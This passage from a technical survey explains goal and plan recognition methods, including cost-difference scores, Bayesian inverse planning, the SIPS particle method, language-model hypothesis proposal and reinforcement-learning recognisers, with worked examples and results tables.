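Ramírez and Geffner tested the score with three planners. The first always finds an optimal plan, the second keeps improving its plans until it reaches a limit of 240 seconds per recognition problem, and the third, a greedy planner, stops at the first plan it finds. The table covers the Block Words problems, where 20 candidate words require 40 plans. Each cell gives accuracy, spread and time, averaged over 15 problems.

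| Share of plan observed | Optimal planner | Time-limited planner | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1, 6.00, 1,184 s | 0.75, 4.75, 228 s | 0, 1.67, 53 s |
| 30% | 1, 3.25, 1,269 s | 1, 3.00, 240 s | 0.50, 2.00, 53 s |
| 50% | 1, 2.23, 1,423 s | 1, 2.23, 242 s | 0.54, 1.23, 53 s |
| 70% | 1, 1.27, 1,788 s | 1, 1.27, 242 s | 0.73, 1.20, 53 s |
| 100% | 1, 1.13, 2,100 s | 1, 1.13, 242 s | 0.73, 1.07, 53 s |

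With at least 30% of the plan observed, the time-limited planner was as accurate as the optimal one and took a fraction of the time. The greedy planner was much less reliable, and with 10% of the plan observed it never ranked the right word first. A greedy plan may cost more than necessary, and the formula magnifies such errors. When β = 1, overstating c(G, O) by two steps while getting the other cost right divides the odds of O given that goal by about seven.

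The greedy planner did better in the other five domains. With half of the plan observed, its accuracy was 1 in four of them and 0.8 in the fifth. For parcel deliveries, it took 5 seconds, while the optimal planner took 813.

These results are limited evidence about inefficient actors, because in four of the six domains, including Block Words, the observations came from optimal plans, which the 2009 rule could have handled too. Sampling observations from a planner's output may also favour recognisers that rely on planners. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) addresses this problem with datasets that contain several plans for each goal.

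The running times matter more for practical use. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* notes that recognizing goals this way is no easier than planning, which is intractable in the worst case, and offers a single pass through a language model as an alternative. The idea is still in use, however. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* computes two optimal costs for every goal, and *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) works in the other direction, using a theory of goal recognition to derive better distance estimates for planners.

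### Ranking destinations from one location

Masters and Sardina show that half of the planner calls are mostly unnecessary, because c(G, not O) nearly always equals c(G). If the observed actions are inefficient for a goal, no optimal plan contains them, so every optimal plan is a "not O" plan. If the actions are efficient but some optimal plan doesn't contain them, that plan also costs c(G). The two costs differ only when every optimal plan contains the observations, as with goal M above. This is rarer in household tasks than on a map, because the order of steps often doesn't matter. Someone cooking pasta can fill the pan before or after opening the packet, so whichever order is observed, the other order gives a plan with the same cost.

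The exception does occur on railways. A passenger boards a Circle Line train at Edgware Road in London, and an observer spots her at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street all lie further along the line, in that order. The simpler score ranks them equally. The 2010 score ranks King's Cross first, because reaching it the other way round the circle would take longest. Masters and Sardina doubt this conclusion, since a sensible passenger to any of the three would be on the same train. The disagreement affects the ranking more than the probabilities. If the other way round were 10 stops longer for one station and 14 stops longer for another, both likelihoods would exceed 0.9999 with β = 1 and a cost of 1 per stop.

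For navigation, Masters and Sardina go further and prove that the ranking does not depend on the actor's route at all. Let s be the actor's starting point, n its current location and g a possible destination. Let K be the cost of the cheapest path from s to n through all the observed locations. The cheapest path to g that includes the observations then costs K + c(n, g), so the simpler cost difference is

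Δ(g) = K + c(n, g) − c(s, g)

K is the same for every destination. Subtracting the values for two destinations therefore removes it:

Δ(g₁) − Δ(g₂) = [c(n, g₁) − c(s, g₁)] − [c(n, g₂) − c(s, g₂)]

With equal priors, the destination whose distance from the actor has shrunk the most since the start ranks first, even if another destination is now nearer.

Masters and Sardina apply this to an airport, where a surveillance system is used to infer whether a passenger is heading for a particular gate. She may cross the terminal several times to buy a newspaper, find a toilet and get coffee. Tracking these detours would not change the ranking of gates, which depends only on the door she came in by and where she is now. Suppose gate 1 is 200 metres from the door and gate 2 is 300 metres, and she is now 120 metres from gate 1 and 180 from gate 2. She is 80 metres closer to gate 1 than when she came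 in and 120 metres closer to gate 2, so gate 2 ranks first although gate 1 is nearer.

The airport can work out such rankings for every spot in the terminal before anyone arrives. It can also calculate a radius around a gate within which that gate must rank first. For gate g and one rival gate h, the radius is

r = [c(g, h) + c(s, g) − c(s, h)] / 2

When a destination has several rivals, its radius is the smallest of the values calculated against each one. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, two destinations are 9 units apart, and the start is 8 units from one and 11 from the other. Their radii are 3 and 6, respectively. If one destination lies directly on the way to another, the nearer one has a radius of zero, because a person standing there may just be walking past.

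On 774 problems, set on video-game maps and in connected rooms, the single-location score always ranked the same goal first as the other scores did. In the room layouts, when the observations were a random fifth of the points on an optimal path, the 2010 score took 68 seconds per problem, the simpler score 3.3 and the single-location score 2.9. However, the probabilities differed, because K cancels when one Δ is subtracted from another but not inside 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). In some settings, the probability of the true goal differed by more than 0.4 on average. An airport could therefore use the single-location score to decide which gate to watch, but not to raise an alarm when a goal's probability reaches 0.9.

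The proof also requires that a location reveal everything that matters about the actor's situation. Masters and Sardina give several cases where it doesn't:

- An observer sees someone load a gun and later arrive at the airport. The candidate goals are a holiday and shooting an ambassador. The last observation alone, "at the airport", leaves out the gun.
- A car sets out with 10 litres of petrol. One destination needs 8 litres and the other 12, so a driver going to the second must stop for petrol on the way. K is then no longer the same for both.
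- In a kitchen with only one glass, someone takes the glass, drops it, and gets milk from the fridge. The milk fits both a glass of milk and a cup of tea, but the broken glass rules out the first.

Even where the proof holds, the result shows a weakness in using the cost difference. The cost difference ranks the possible goals the same way whether someone zigzagged between many gates or walked straight to the same spot, although the straight walk is surely better evidence of their goal.

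### Missing and false observations

In the 2010 score, the plan that has to match the observations must include all of them, even false ones. If a camera wrongly reports that Alice took a glass, the coffee plan must include taking one, and this unnecessary step counts against coffee as her goal.

*Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea, 2016) lets a plan leave out an observation, but adds a penalty for doing so. It adds a second penalty for anything that should have been visible under the plan but wasn't observed. The planner looks for plans with a low total of action costs and penalties. A coffee plan can then leave out the false observation of a glass and take a fixed penalty. Observations can also be facts, such as "the mug is on the counter", which suits sensors that detect the results of actions more easily than the actions themselves. The method generates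 several good or varied plans, so it doesn't base a goal's probability on just one.

Sohrabi and colleagues found that this improved goal recognition in most domains when the observations were unreliable. Someone still has to set the penalties, and a plan can skip a real but inefficient action just as it skips a false one. Masters and Sardina (2019) point out in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that the method is also biased against distant goals. When an actor wanders, its path is about equally odd for every goal, but the plan for a distant goal has more unobserved steps and so incurs more penalties.

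### Reusing and estimating costs

*Mirroring* (Vered, 2018) reduces the planning needed for online recognition. The recogniser computes c(G) once for each goal. After each observation, it adds up the cost of the path so far and plans only the lowest-cost way to finish. To reduce planning further, it can keep its previous plan while the actor is still following it, and drop a goal when the actor turns away from that goal by more than a set angle.

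Vered developed the method partly for continuous spaces, where c(G, not O) has little meaning because a path can avoid an observed point by passing just to one side of it, at almost no extra cost. The method instead scores each goal by the ratio c(G) / c(G, O), which is 1 for a perfectly efficient actor and falls as the waste increases. The same amount of waste lowers the ratio less for a distant goal than for a near one. Suppose two goals are 5 and 10 steps from the start, and the actor walks a 20-step loop back to where it began. The loop is no evidence for either goal, and Δ is 20 for both. But the ratios are 5/25 = 0.20 and 10/30 = 0.33, so the more distant goal scores higher.

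Estimating the costs is faster than planning. In *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates*, E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith use a plan graph, a layered chart of the facts and actions that could be reached after each step. The program passes cost estimates forward through the layers and adjusts them for pairs of facts that cost more or less to achieve together than separately. It then removes whatever conflicts with the observations and estimates the costs again.

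When the recogniser saw complete plans in a blocks domain, the estimates ranked the true goal first every time, in about one second per problem. The 2010 method with an optimal planner was equally accurate but took 705 seconds. With half of each plan observed, accuracy fell to 0.40 for the estimates and stayed at 1 for the optimal planner, though it tied about four goals on average. In a kitchen domain, the estimates were always right and took under 0.3 seconds. How much accuracy is lost by estimating therefore depends heavily on the domain and on how much the recogniser sees.

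Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues (2020), in *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning*, estimate the cost difference with linear programming, a standard method for minimising a total subject to constraints. The program finds how many times each action occurs, without building a plan. These counts must meet conditions that hold for every valid plan, such as including the landmarks. They solve the program twice for each goal, the second time requiring every observed action to occur at least as often as it was observed. The difference between the two totals is their estimate of Δ, and the goal with the smallest difference ranks first.

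In one example, two goals each cost 3 without the observations and 7 and 9 with them, so the differences are 4 and 6. The number of goals the recogniser returns depends on how much of the plan it seems to have missed. The lowest-cost plan that fits the observations has 7 actions. If the recogniser has observed only one action, it multiplies the smallest difference by 1 + 6/7 and accepts every goal with a difference up to 7.4, which includes both. If it has observed four, it multiplies by 1 + 3/7, which lowers the limit to 5.7 and leaves only the first goal. With a landmark recogniser, someone must choose such a margin in advance.

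When every action is observed correctly, ranking goals by the total cost of a plan that includes the observed actions always puts the true goal first, alone or tied. If the actor took k actions at a cost of 1 each, the total for the true goal is k, and no other goal can have a lower total because its plan must include the same k actions. Meneguzzi and colleagues also added at least two false actions to each problem and found their method more accurate than both the 2009 method and the landmark scores, with a lower spread. It was not always faster, taking about 12 seconds per problem with complete blocks plans, compared with 7 for the 2009 method.

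### Losing confidence when the actor wanders

Masters and Sardina show that the 2010 score makes a recogniser more sure of its answer when an actor starts walking in circles, although one would expect it to become less sure. If two goals have Δ values of 0 and 2, and β = 1, their likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.12, so the first goal is about four times as probable as the second. If the actor then walks a loop that adds 10 to both values, the likelihoods become tiny, but their ratio rises to more than seven. The "1 +" in the formula keeps any likelihood from exceeding one, which reduces the leading goal's advantage when its Δ is small. This effect disappears as Δ grows.

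Masters and Sardina therefore remove the "1 +" and use exp(−βΔ) as the score, so a loop that costs the same for every goal cancels out. They also let β depend on the actor's behaviour so that confidence can fall. β is the highest value of c(G) / c(G, O) across the goals, raised to a chosen power. It is 1 if the actor's path is optimal for at least one goal, and it falls towards zero as the path becomes wasteful for all of them.

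The table shows the probability of the leading goal among three candidates when an actor heads efficiently towards it at first and then keeps looping back to the same cell. The power is set to 2.

| Visit to the cell | 2010 score, β = 0.1 | Self-adjusting score | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Tenth | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.005 |

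By the tenth visit, the self-adjusting score gives the three goals almost equal probabilities. On a zigzag path, the 2010 score with β = 1 gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and later gave another more than 0.99, while the self-adjusting score gave those goals 0.63 and 0.60 at the same points. A robot using the self-adjusting score would be less likely to set off for the wrong item and then switch to another.

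The adjustment changes the recogniser's confidence, but with equal priors it never changes which goal ranks first. The evidence for it consists of proofs and these worked paths, with no calibration test. Confidence also does not recover when the actor starts heading directly for a goal. If Alice paces the kitchen for a minute and then goes straight to the coffee tin, the pacing still counts towards c(G, O), so β stays low for the rest of the morning. Masters and Sardina leave the problem of restoring confidence for future work.

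## Scoring goals by how likely each action would be

A recogniser can also score an actor's choices one at a time. For each candidate goal, it calculates how probable each observed action would be if the actor had that goal, given what else the actor could have done. It multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole observation sequence, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the goal's posterior probability. Cognitive scientists call this *Bayesian inverse planning* because it inverts a model of how actors choose actions to reach their goals.

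### One turn at a junction

Let Q(s, a, G) be the cost of taking action a in state s, plus the lowest remaining cost of reaching goal G from wherever a leads. The Boltzmann rule from the previous section, applied to single actions instead of whole plans, gives

P(a | s, G) = exp(−β Q(s, a, G)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′, G))

where the sum covers every action a′ that the actor could take in s. Researchers call this formula a softmax. The likelihood of a complete sequence of actions is the product

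P(O | G) = P(a₁ | s₁, G) × P(a₂ | s₂, G) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, G)

Suppose an actor at a junction can turn left or right. Both turns cost the same, so only the remaining cost matters.

| Goal | Remaining cost after left | Remaining cost after right | P(left), β = 1 | P(left), β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The actor turns left. With equal priors, the posterior for A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88 if β = 1, and 0.62 if β = 0.25. At the lower β, the actor prefers efficient routes less strongly, so one turn is weaker evidence of its goal. If A had a prior of only 0.1, the same turn with β = 1 would give it a posterior of 0.45.

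Now suppose that every step has a cost of 1, and that after one step the actor turns round and walks back to the junction. For an actor going to A, turning back takes two more steps than going on, so its probability is 0.12. For an actor going to B, turning back is the shorter route, and its probability is 0.88. The likelihood of the two actions is therefore 0.88 × 0.12 for A and 0.12 × 0.88 for B, and the posterior returns to 0.5, its value before the actor left the junction.

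### How this differs from scoring whole plans

For the single left turn, the 2010 score of Ramírez and Geffner gives the same likelihoods, 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, because the cost difference Δ is −2 for A and 2 for B. The methods give different results when the actor has more options. If a junction has four exits that are equally good for reaching G, the softmax gives each a probability of 0.25, while the 2010 score gives each 0.5 because it does not depend on the number of alternatives.

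However, the softmax at each junction does not account for how many plans follow each option. If one lowest-cost plan starts with a left turn and three start with a right turn, it still gives each turn a probability of 0.5.

Earlier wasted steps also affect later evidence less in inverse planning with a fixed β, because it scores each new step from the agent's current position. If Alice paces the kitchen and then walks straight to the coffee tin, the pacing may leave the posterior almost flat, but the walk shifts it as much as it would have without the pacing. The self-adjusting score of Masters and Sardina leaves her goal uncertain despite the direct walk.

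The method can also handle actions with uncertain results, such as a golf shot that may land in the rough, by using expected costs. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, because the recogniser needs the remaining cost to each goal for every option the actor passes up. In a small maze, it can calculate these costs for all squares in advance, but larger problems have far too many states for that.

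### Comparison with human judgements

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people infer goals in this way. They drew partly on studies of infants, who expect a moving shape to take an efficient route to its target even when the surroundings change.

In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The experimenters described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of the goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewer chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. The experiment used 99 of these animations.

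Baker and colleagues compared four models of the viewer:

- The first assumes one fixed goal, so it can explain a detour only as random error.
- The second lets the goal change after any action, with probability γ.
- The third allows a stop at a subgoal on the way to the final goal.
- The fourth is a simple rule of thumb that uses only the latest move and ignores the rest of the path.

The larger γ is, the less weight the second model gives to earlier actions. At the junction, the posterior for A after the left turn was 0.88. If γ is 0.25 and a change of goal means a fresh draw between A and B, the probability that A is still the goal at the next step is 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.79. The second model reduces to the first when γ = 0 and to the rule of thumb when γ = 1.

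The model with changing goals fitted people's ratings best in this experiment, with β = 2 and γ = 0.25. For example, it captured the difference in ratings between two displays in which the dot took the same path around a wall. The path suited goals A and B almost equally. When the wall was solid, viewers gave A and B similar probabilities until the dot had passed it. When the wall had a gap, they gave B a much lower probability by the seventh step, because a dot heading for B could have taken the shortcut through the gap.

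These results concern how people judge goals, and a model that closely reproduces those judgements will also reproduce people's mistakes. The experimenters also chose β and γ to fit the ratings. The viewers knew the whole maze and all three possible goals.

### When the actor is misinformed

The calculation at the junction assumes that the actor knows where A and B are. An actor who has them the wrong way round will turn left to reach B. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this mistake, whatever the goal, and β = 1. The recogniser then has to consider four combinations of goal and belief.

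| Goal | Actor's belief | Prior | P(left) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| A | Reversed | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| B | Correct | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| B | Reversed | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The posterior for A falls from 0.88 to about 0.73. The table also shows that if the actor wants B, it is probably misinformed, which is useful to a robot that could point out the right way. If the chance of a reversed belief were 50%, the turn would carry no information about the goal.

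Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied such inferences with a story about food trucks. A student leaves his office to find lunch and sees a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. A method that considers only the effort of reaching real locations could not have inferred this goal, because the Mexican truck was not there.

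In their model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and chooses actions by a softmax over how well he expects each to turn out. The recogniser starts with a range of possible preferences and initial beliefs, calculates how probable the observed walk is under each pair, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each pair is given the walk.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's preferences and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, participants could not see where the trucks were and had to infer their locations from how an actor with known preferences searched for them. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

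| Model | Preferences | Beliefs | Locations of hidden trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the inferred preferences worse, which supports inferring beliefs and preferences together. Two details weaken the result. The simple model based on direction of movement matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, although it needed five fitted weights. And the 0.91 for preferences came almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as whether the student turned back. Among scenarios of the same type, Baker and colleagues found that the full model could barely predict which preference ratings would be higher.

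### Searching drawers

An actor may also know that its information is incomplete and act to improve it. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, extended their planning approach to such actors in 2011. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of an actor who chooses actions without seeing the full state of the world.) In their example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both, with priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. He considers these locations possible:

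| Item | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The agent overlooks an item in front of him one time in five. He opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. Reopening drawer 1 would be pointless if he never missed anything. But if he wants A and has missed it in both drawers, it is more likely to be in drawer 1 (60%) than in drawer 2 (40%). If he wanted B, the most likely place after two failed searches would be drawer 3, at 68%. From these actions, the method gives a posterior probability of 0.53 that he wants only A, 0.31 that he wants only B and 0.16 that he wants both.

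The recogniser may have missed some actions, such as looking in drawer 3, so it can't just multiply the probabilities of the actions it saw. Ramírez and Geffner therefore simulate many complete searches for each goal, with the actor choosing by the softmax rule. The likelihood of the observed actions given a goal is the share of that goal's simulated searches that contain those actions in the order they were observed.

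With 10,000 simulations per goal and 30% of the actions observed, the true goal ranked first in 77% of the drawer problems and 73% of the problems about cooking one of five dishes. With 70% observed, the figures rose to 93% and 95%. Each observation sequence took about 39 seconds for the drawer problems and 95 seconds for the cooking problems. The test actors always chose the action that looked best to them, so these results do not show how well the method works when actors are careless.

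These tests also gave the recogniser the actor's initial beliefs. Ramírez and Geffner suggest removing this assumption by listing possible initial beliefs and computing a posterior over pairs of goals and beliefs, as the food-truck model does.

### Actors who plan only a little ahead

The softmax treats a wasteful action as a random slip by someone who knows how efficient every option is. But many wasteful actions come from correctly carrying out a poor plan. For example, Alice may take the coffee grounds to the machine and only then realise that the filters are still in the cupboard.

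*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models actors of this kind. The actor searches for a plan but gives up after considering a limited number of states, 38 on average in the paper's main tests. It then follows a partial plan to the most promising state it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is partly random, so two actors with the same goal may form different plans.

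The recogniser cannot list every plan such an actor might form. Instead, it maintains a set of *particles*, each of which is one guess at the actor's goal and its plan so far. The method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works as follows:

1. Draw a set of goals from the prior, one for each particle. The main tests used ten particles per goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, extend each particle by one step. If its plan already covers this step, no planning is necessary. Otherwise, run the limited search to add a new partial plan.
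3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if that plan were the real one. In a maze, a prediction that is one square off divides the weight by about 3,000.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, *resample*: copy the heavy particles and drop the light ones.
5. Optionally, revise some particles by trying a goal that now looks close, or by replanning from about the point where the particle's plan and the actor's path diverged. This can bring back a goal that resampling had removed.
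6. Add up the weights for each goal and divide by the total to get the posterior.

For example, suppose a maze has three gems, with ten equally weighted particles for each. The actor's next step matches the predictions of 2 red-gem particles, 6 yellow-gem particles and 8 blue-gem particles. If the other particles' weights become negligible, the posterior probabilities for red, yellow and blue are 2/16, 6/16 and 8/16, or about 0.13, 0.38 and 0.50.

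The table compares SIPS with ordinary inverse planning, in which the actor knows the costs and sometimes slips. The accuracy figures are for the halfway point of the actor's path. The third column shows the results of ordinary inverse planning when it received in advance the states the actors would visit, which would be impossible in real use.

| Domain and number of goals | SIPS | Ordinary inverse planning | Same, with states given | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, ordinary |
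|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 154 |
| Block words, 5 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 4.2 | 64 |
| Server attacks, 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 28 | 1,069 |

Much of SIPS's advantage over ordinary inverse planning comes from needing less computation. In the server-attack domain, which has around 10³⁰ states, ordinary inverse planning could not compute the remaining costs and did no better than guessing. When given the right states, it beat SIPS there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a method based on the cost difference. Halfway through optimal paths, this method ranked the true goal first in every gem problem, compared with 73% for SIPS, but it took up to 30 times as long across the tests.

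SIPS has a clearer advantage when the actor makes a serious mistake. In one gem problem, each key opens one door and then disappears. The blue gem lies behind more than one door, and the actor has one key. Two more keys lie at the bottom of the maze, but the actor ignores them, walks to the first door and uses its key. After that, it can never reach the blue gem.

SIPS identified the blue gem as the likely goal when the actor turned towards the door, and still did so after the mistake. An actor who plans only a few steps ahead would open the door because that brings it closer to the gem. The cost-difference method could no longer find a plan for reaching the blue gem, so it gave all three gems equal probabilities. In a similar problem, it rated the yellow gem most likely because that was the only one the actor could still get. A robot using this method would conclude that the actor did not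 want the blue gem when the actor most needed help to reach it.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the actor's goal on ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with ordinary inverse planning. One reason for the difference is that ordinary inverse planning treats backtracking as a slip that cancels an earlier slip, as at the junction. SIPS can treat it as the result of a discovery, such as the actor realising that a second door needs a second key. The goal inferred by SIPS changed as soon as the actor turned back, as did people's judgements.

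SIPS also worked on the actions of real people, who may not plan as the model assumes. It ranked the true goal first in 79% of gem problems and 73% of block problems when given the first three quarters of the paths of five volunteers. The failed-plan results depend on the optional revision step, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found hard to tune and left out of the accuracy tests.

### Goals that nobody listed

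All these methods choose from a list of goals that someone wrote beforehand, so a better model of Alice's planning does not help if her goal is not on the list. A longer list helps only partly, because people can have endlessly many goals and each one added requires more computation. Several recent systems instead use a language model to propose a few hypotheses that suit the situation, then weigh them with Bayes' rule. These systems differ mainly in how they estimate the likelihood of the actions under each hypothesis.

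*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is given a certain goal and belief. The system answers questions about what characters in a story or video want or believe. The language model extracts the events, proposes possible goals, beliefs and perceptions, and estimates the other probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds another hidden variable or an earlier event and calculates again. A small penalty for each variable keeps the number of variables small.

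In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey chews them without her knowledge, and she then starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The system's first model leaves out her actions and gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh. The system then adds her goal and actions, which helps because a florist who knew about the damage would be unlikely to start the bouquet.

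Over five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly. GPT-4o, the 2024 language model that it used for every step, answered 63.4% correctly on its own. When people specified which variables to consider, AutoToM's score rose to 82.7%, so choosing them automatically lowered accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and gives inaccurate likelihoods for similar ones. Bayes' rule cannot correct these errors, because the language model is the only source of the likelihoods.

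A planner can independently check a proposed goal. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses one to teach a robot arm tasks from one to three demonstrations. A model that processes images and text proposes what the demonstrator may have intended and writes each proposal as a short program, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". The planner then finds other ways to achieve the same aim and compares them with the demonstration. A detour supports a proposed subgoal only if a more direct route was available. A plan also scores higher if there are many efficient ways to carry it out, so the method partly accounts for the number of alternatives.

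A specific explanation scores higher than a general one when the evidence warrants the extra detail. Suppose a demonstrator moves a mug to a coaster and holds it upright throughout. "Put the mug on the coaster" fits, but few of the easy ways of doing that would happen to keep the mug upright. The demonstration is much more likely if the goal is "Put it there without tipping it". The system returns the scores to the proposing model, which revises its programs, and the cycle repeats.

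In simulated sorting tasks with three demonstrations, the inferred program led to the right behaviour in new scenes 59% of the time, compared with 22% when the model that proposed the programs also had to evaluate them. Zandonati and colleagues also tested four long tasks on the robot, and the system inferred the right intention in three. Its planned behaviour was correct in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the figure after three demonstrations fell to 10%. Four tasks are a small test, but the drop suggests that weighing the programs matters as much as proposing them. The posterior still covers only programs the model has proposed, so, as with a fixed list, the system cannot infer the right program if it is missing.

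*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system that works without a planner. A language model writes many short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, such as "patrol the grid clockwise". Shorter programs start with a higher prior. Each program predicts one action at every step. A correct prediction multiplies the program's weight by 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error, and a wrong one multiplies it by ε divided by the number of other actions. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, these factors are 0.9 and 0.02, so one wrong prediction reduces a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that was right.

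ROTE predicts actions and does not infer goals, though a program such as "bring toys to the chairs" comes close to stating one. It was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, including AutoToM. In a grid world where people acted out ten simple routines, ROTE predicted their next actions about as accurately overall as human observers did. It did better than the observers on repetitive patterns such as moving in an L-shape, but the observers were much better at predicting people with a goal to reach, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

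## Learning to recognise goals from data

Most of the recognisers described so far need a person to write a plan library, a domain model, or at least a map with costs in advance. This is very hard for some behaviour, such as walking, where someone would have to list the preconditions and effects of a pedestrian's steps. But there are many recordings of where pedestrians went, and *model-free* goal recognition uses such data instead of a hand-written model.

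In their survey, Amado and colleagues divide model-free methods into two groups. Some learn an approximate domain model and then run an ordinary recogniser on it. Others learn to infer goals directly from behaviour.

### Two ways to use the data

Learning a model first lets a recogniser still use landmarks, cost differences and other planning tools. Researchers have built plan libraries from logs of people's actions, and planning models from pictures of successive states. But if the logs never show an action, the learned model treats it as impossible. For example, if nobody in the logs drinks juice from a mug, taking a glass looks like a landmark for juice, and the recogniser gives juice too low a score when Alice pours hers into a mug. Some systems that learn from pictures need an image of every possible transition to guarantee a complete model.

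Predicting the goal directly from observations is a classification task. A neural network is trained on many observation sequences, each labelled with the true goal, and learns to predict the label. Min and colleagues did this for players of a computer game in 2014. GRNet, a 2023 system by Chiari and colleagues, trains one network per planning domain, which can then handle different problems in that domain. Such networks are fast but need a lot of data. Amado and colleagues report that in one comparison, deep learning could compete with the methods of Ramírez and Geffner only in a few domains, and only with a very large training set. In another comparison, planning did better when the steps of a plan could come in several orders, and learning did better when particular actions went with particular goals. This is probably because a flexible order produces many different sequences, each of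 which is rare in the training data.

A classifier also learns the prior over goals from its training data. If Alice cuts down on coffee, a network trained on her old habits will still give coffee a probability of 0.86 when she takes a mug. A recogniser that learns only the likelihood of actions given each goal can be updated by changing the prior, without retraining.

### Adding up the value of each action

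*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, to learn how an actor with each goal would behave. For each candidate goal, a program practises reaching that goal in a simulator and learns a value function, Q, where Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Higher values of Q are better here, unlike in the previous section, where Q was a cost. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, nothing else earns a reward, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9.

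The resulting recogniser, GRAQL, has three measures for comparing the observed actions with each goal's values. The simplest adds up each goal's values for the observed actions, and the goal with the highest total ranks first.

Suppose a corridor has seven cells, with goal A in cell 1 and goal B in cell 7. An actor in cell 4 moves left twice. After the first move it is two steps from A and four steps from B, so the value for A is 100 × 0.9² = 81 and the value for B is 100 × 0.9⁴, or about 65.6.

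| Observed move | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 to cell 3 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| Cell 3 to cell 2 | 90.0 | 59.0 |
| Total | 171.0 | 124.7 |

A correctly ranks first. But the totals depend on how near each goal is as well as on the actor's direction. If the actor starts in cell 2 and moves right, away from A, the move is worth 81 for A and 65.6 for B, so A still ranks first.

The other two measures avoid this by comparing each action with its alternatives. They turn an action's value into a probability by dividing it by the total value of all the actions available in that state. In cell 2, moving right then has a probability of 0.45 for an actor going to A and 0.55 for one going to B. One measure, based on the KL divergence, scores how far the observed actions depart from these probabilities. The other finds the first observed action with a probability of 0.1 or less, and favours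 goals for which such an action occurs late or never.

Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL on stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a grid. Each domain had ten problems with four similar goals, and the recogniser received between 10% and 100% of the actions. The table shows averages over those levels. Each cell gives the share of problems in which the returned goals included the true one, then the precision, the share of returned goals that were true.

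| Domain | Summed values | KL divergence | Ramírez and Geffner, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 98%, 96% | 94%, 94% | 92%, 56% |
| Hanoi | 100%, 83% | 90%, 90% | 100%, 40% |
| Grid | 70%, 70% | 88%, 88% | 98%, 62% |

The planner-based method included the true goal about as often as GRAQL did, and more often on the grid, but it also returned more wrong goals. GRAQL compares more favourably on the paper's accuracy measure (0.98 against 0.78 for blocks, for example) because accuracy also counts each wrong goal that a recogniser rejects as a correct answer.

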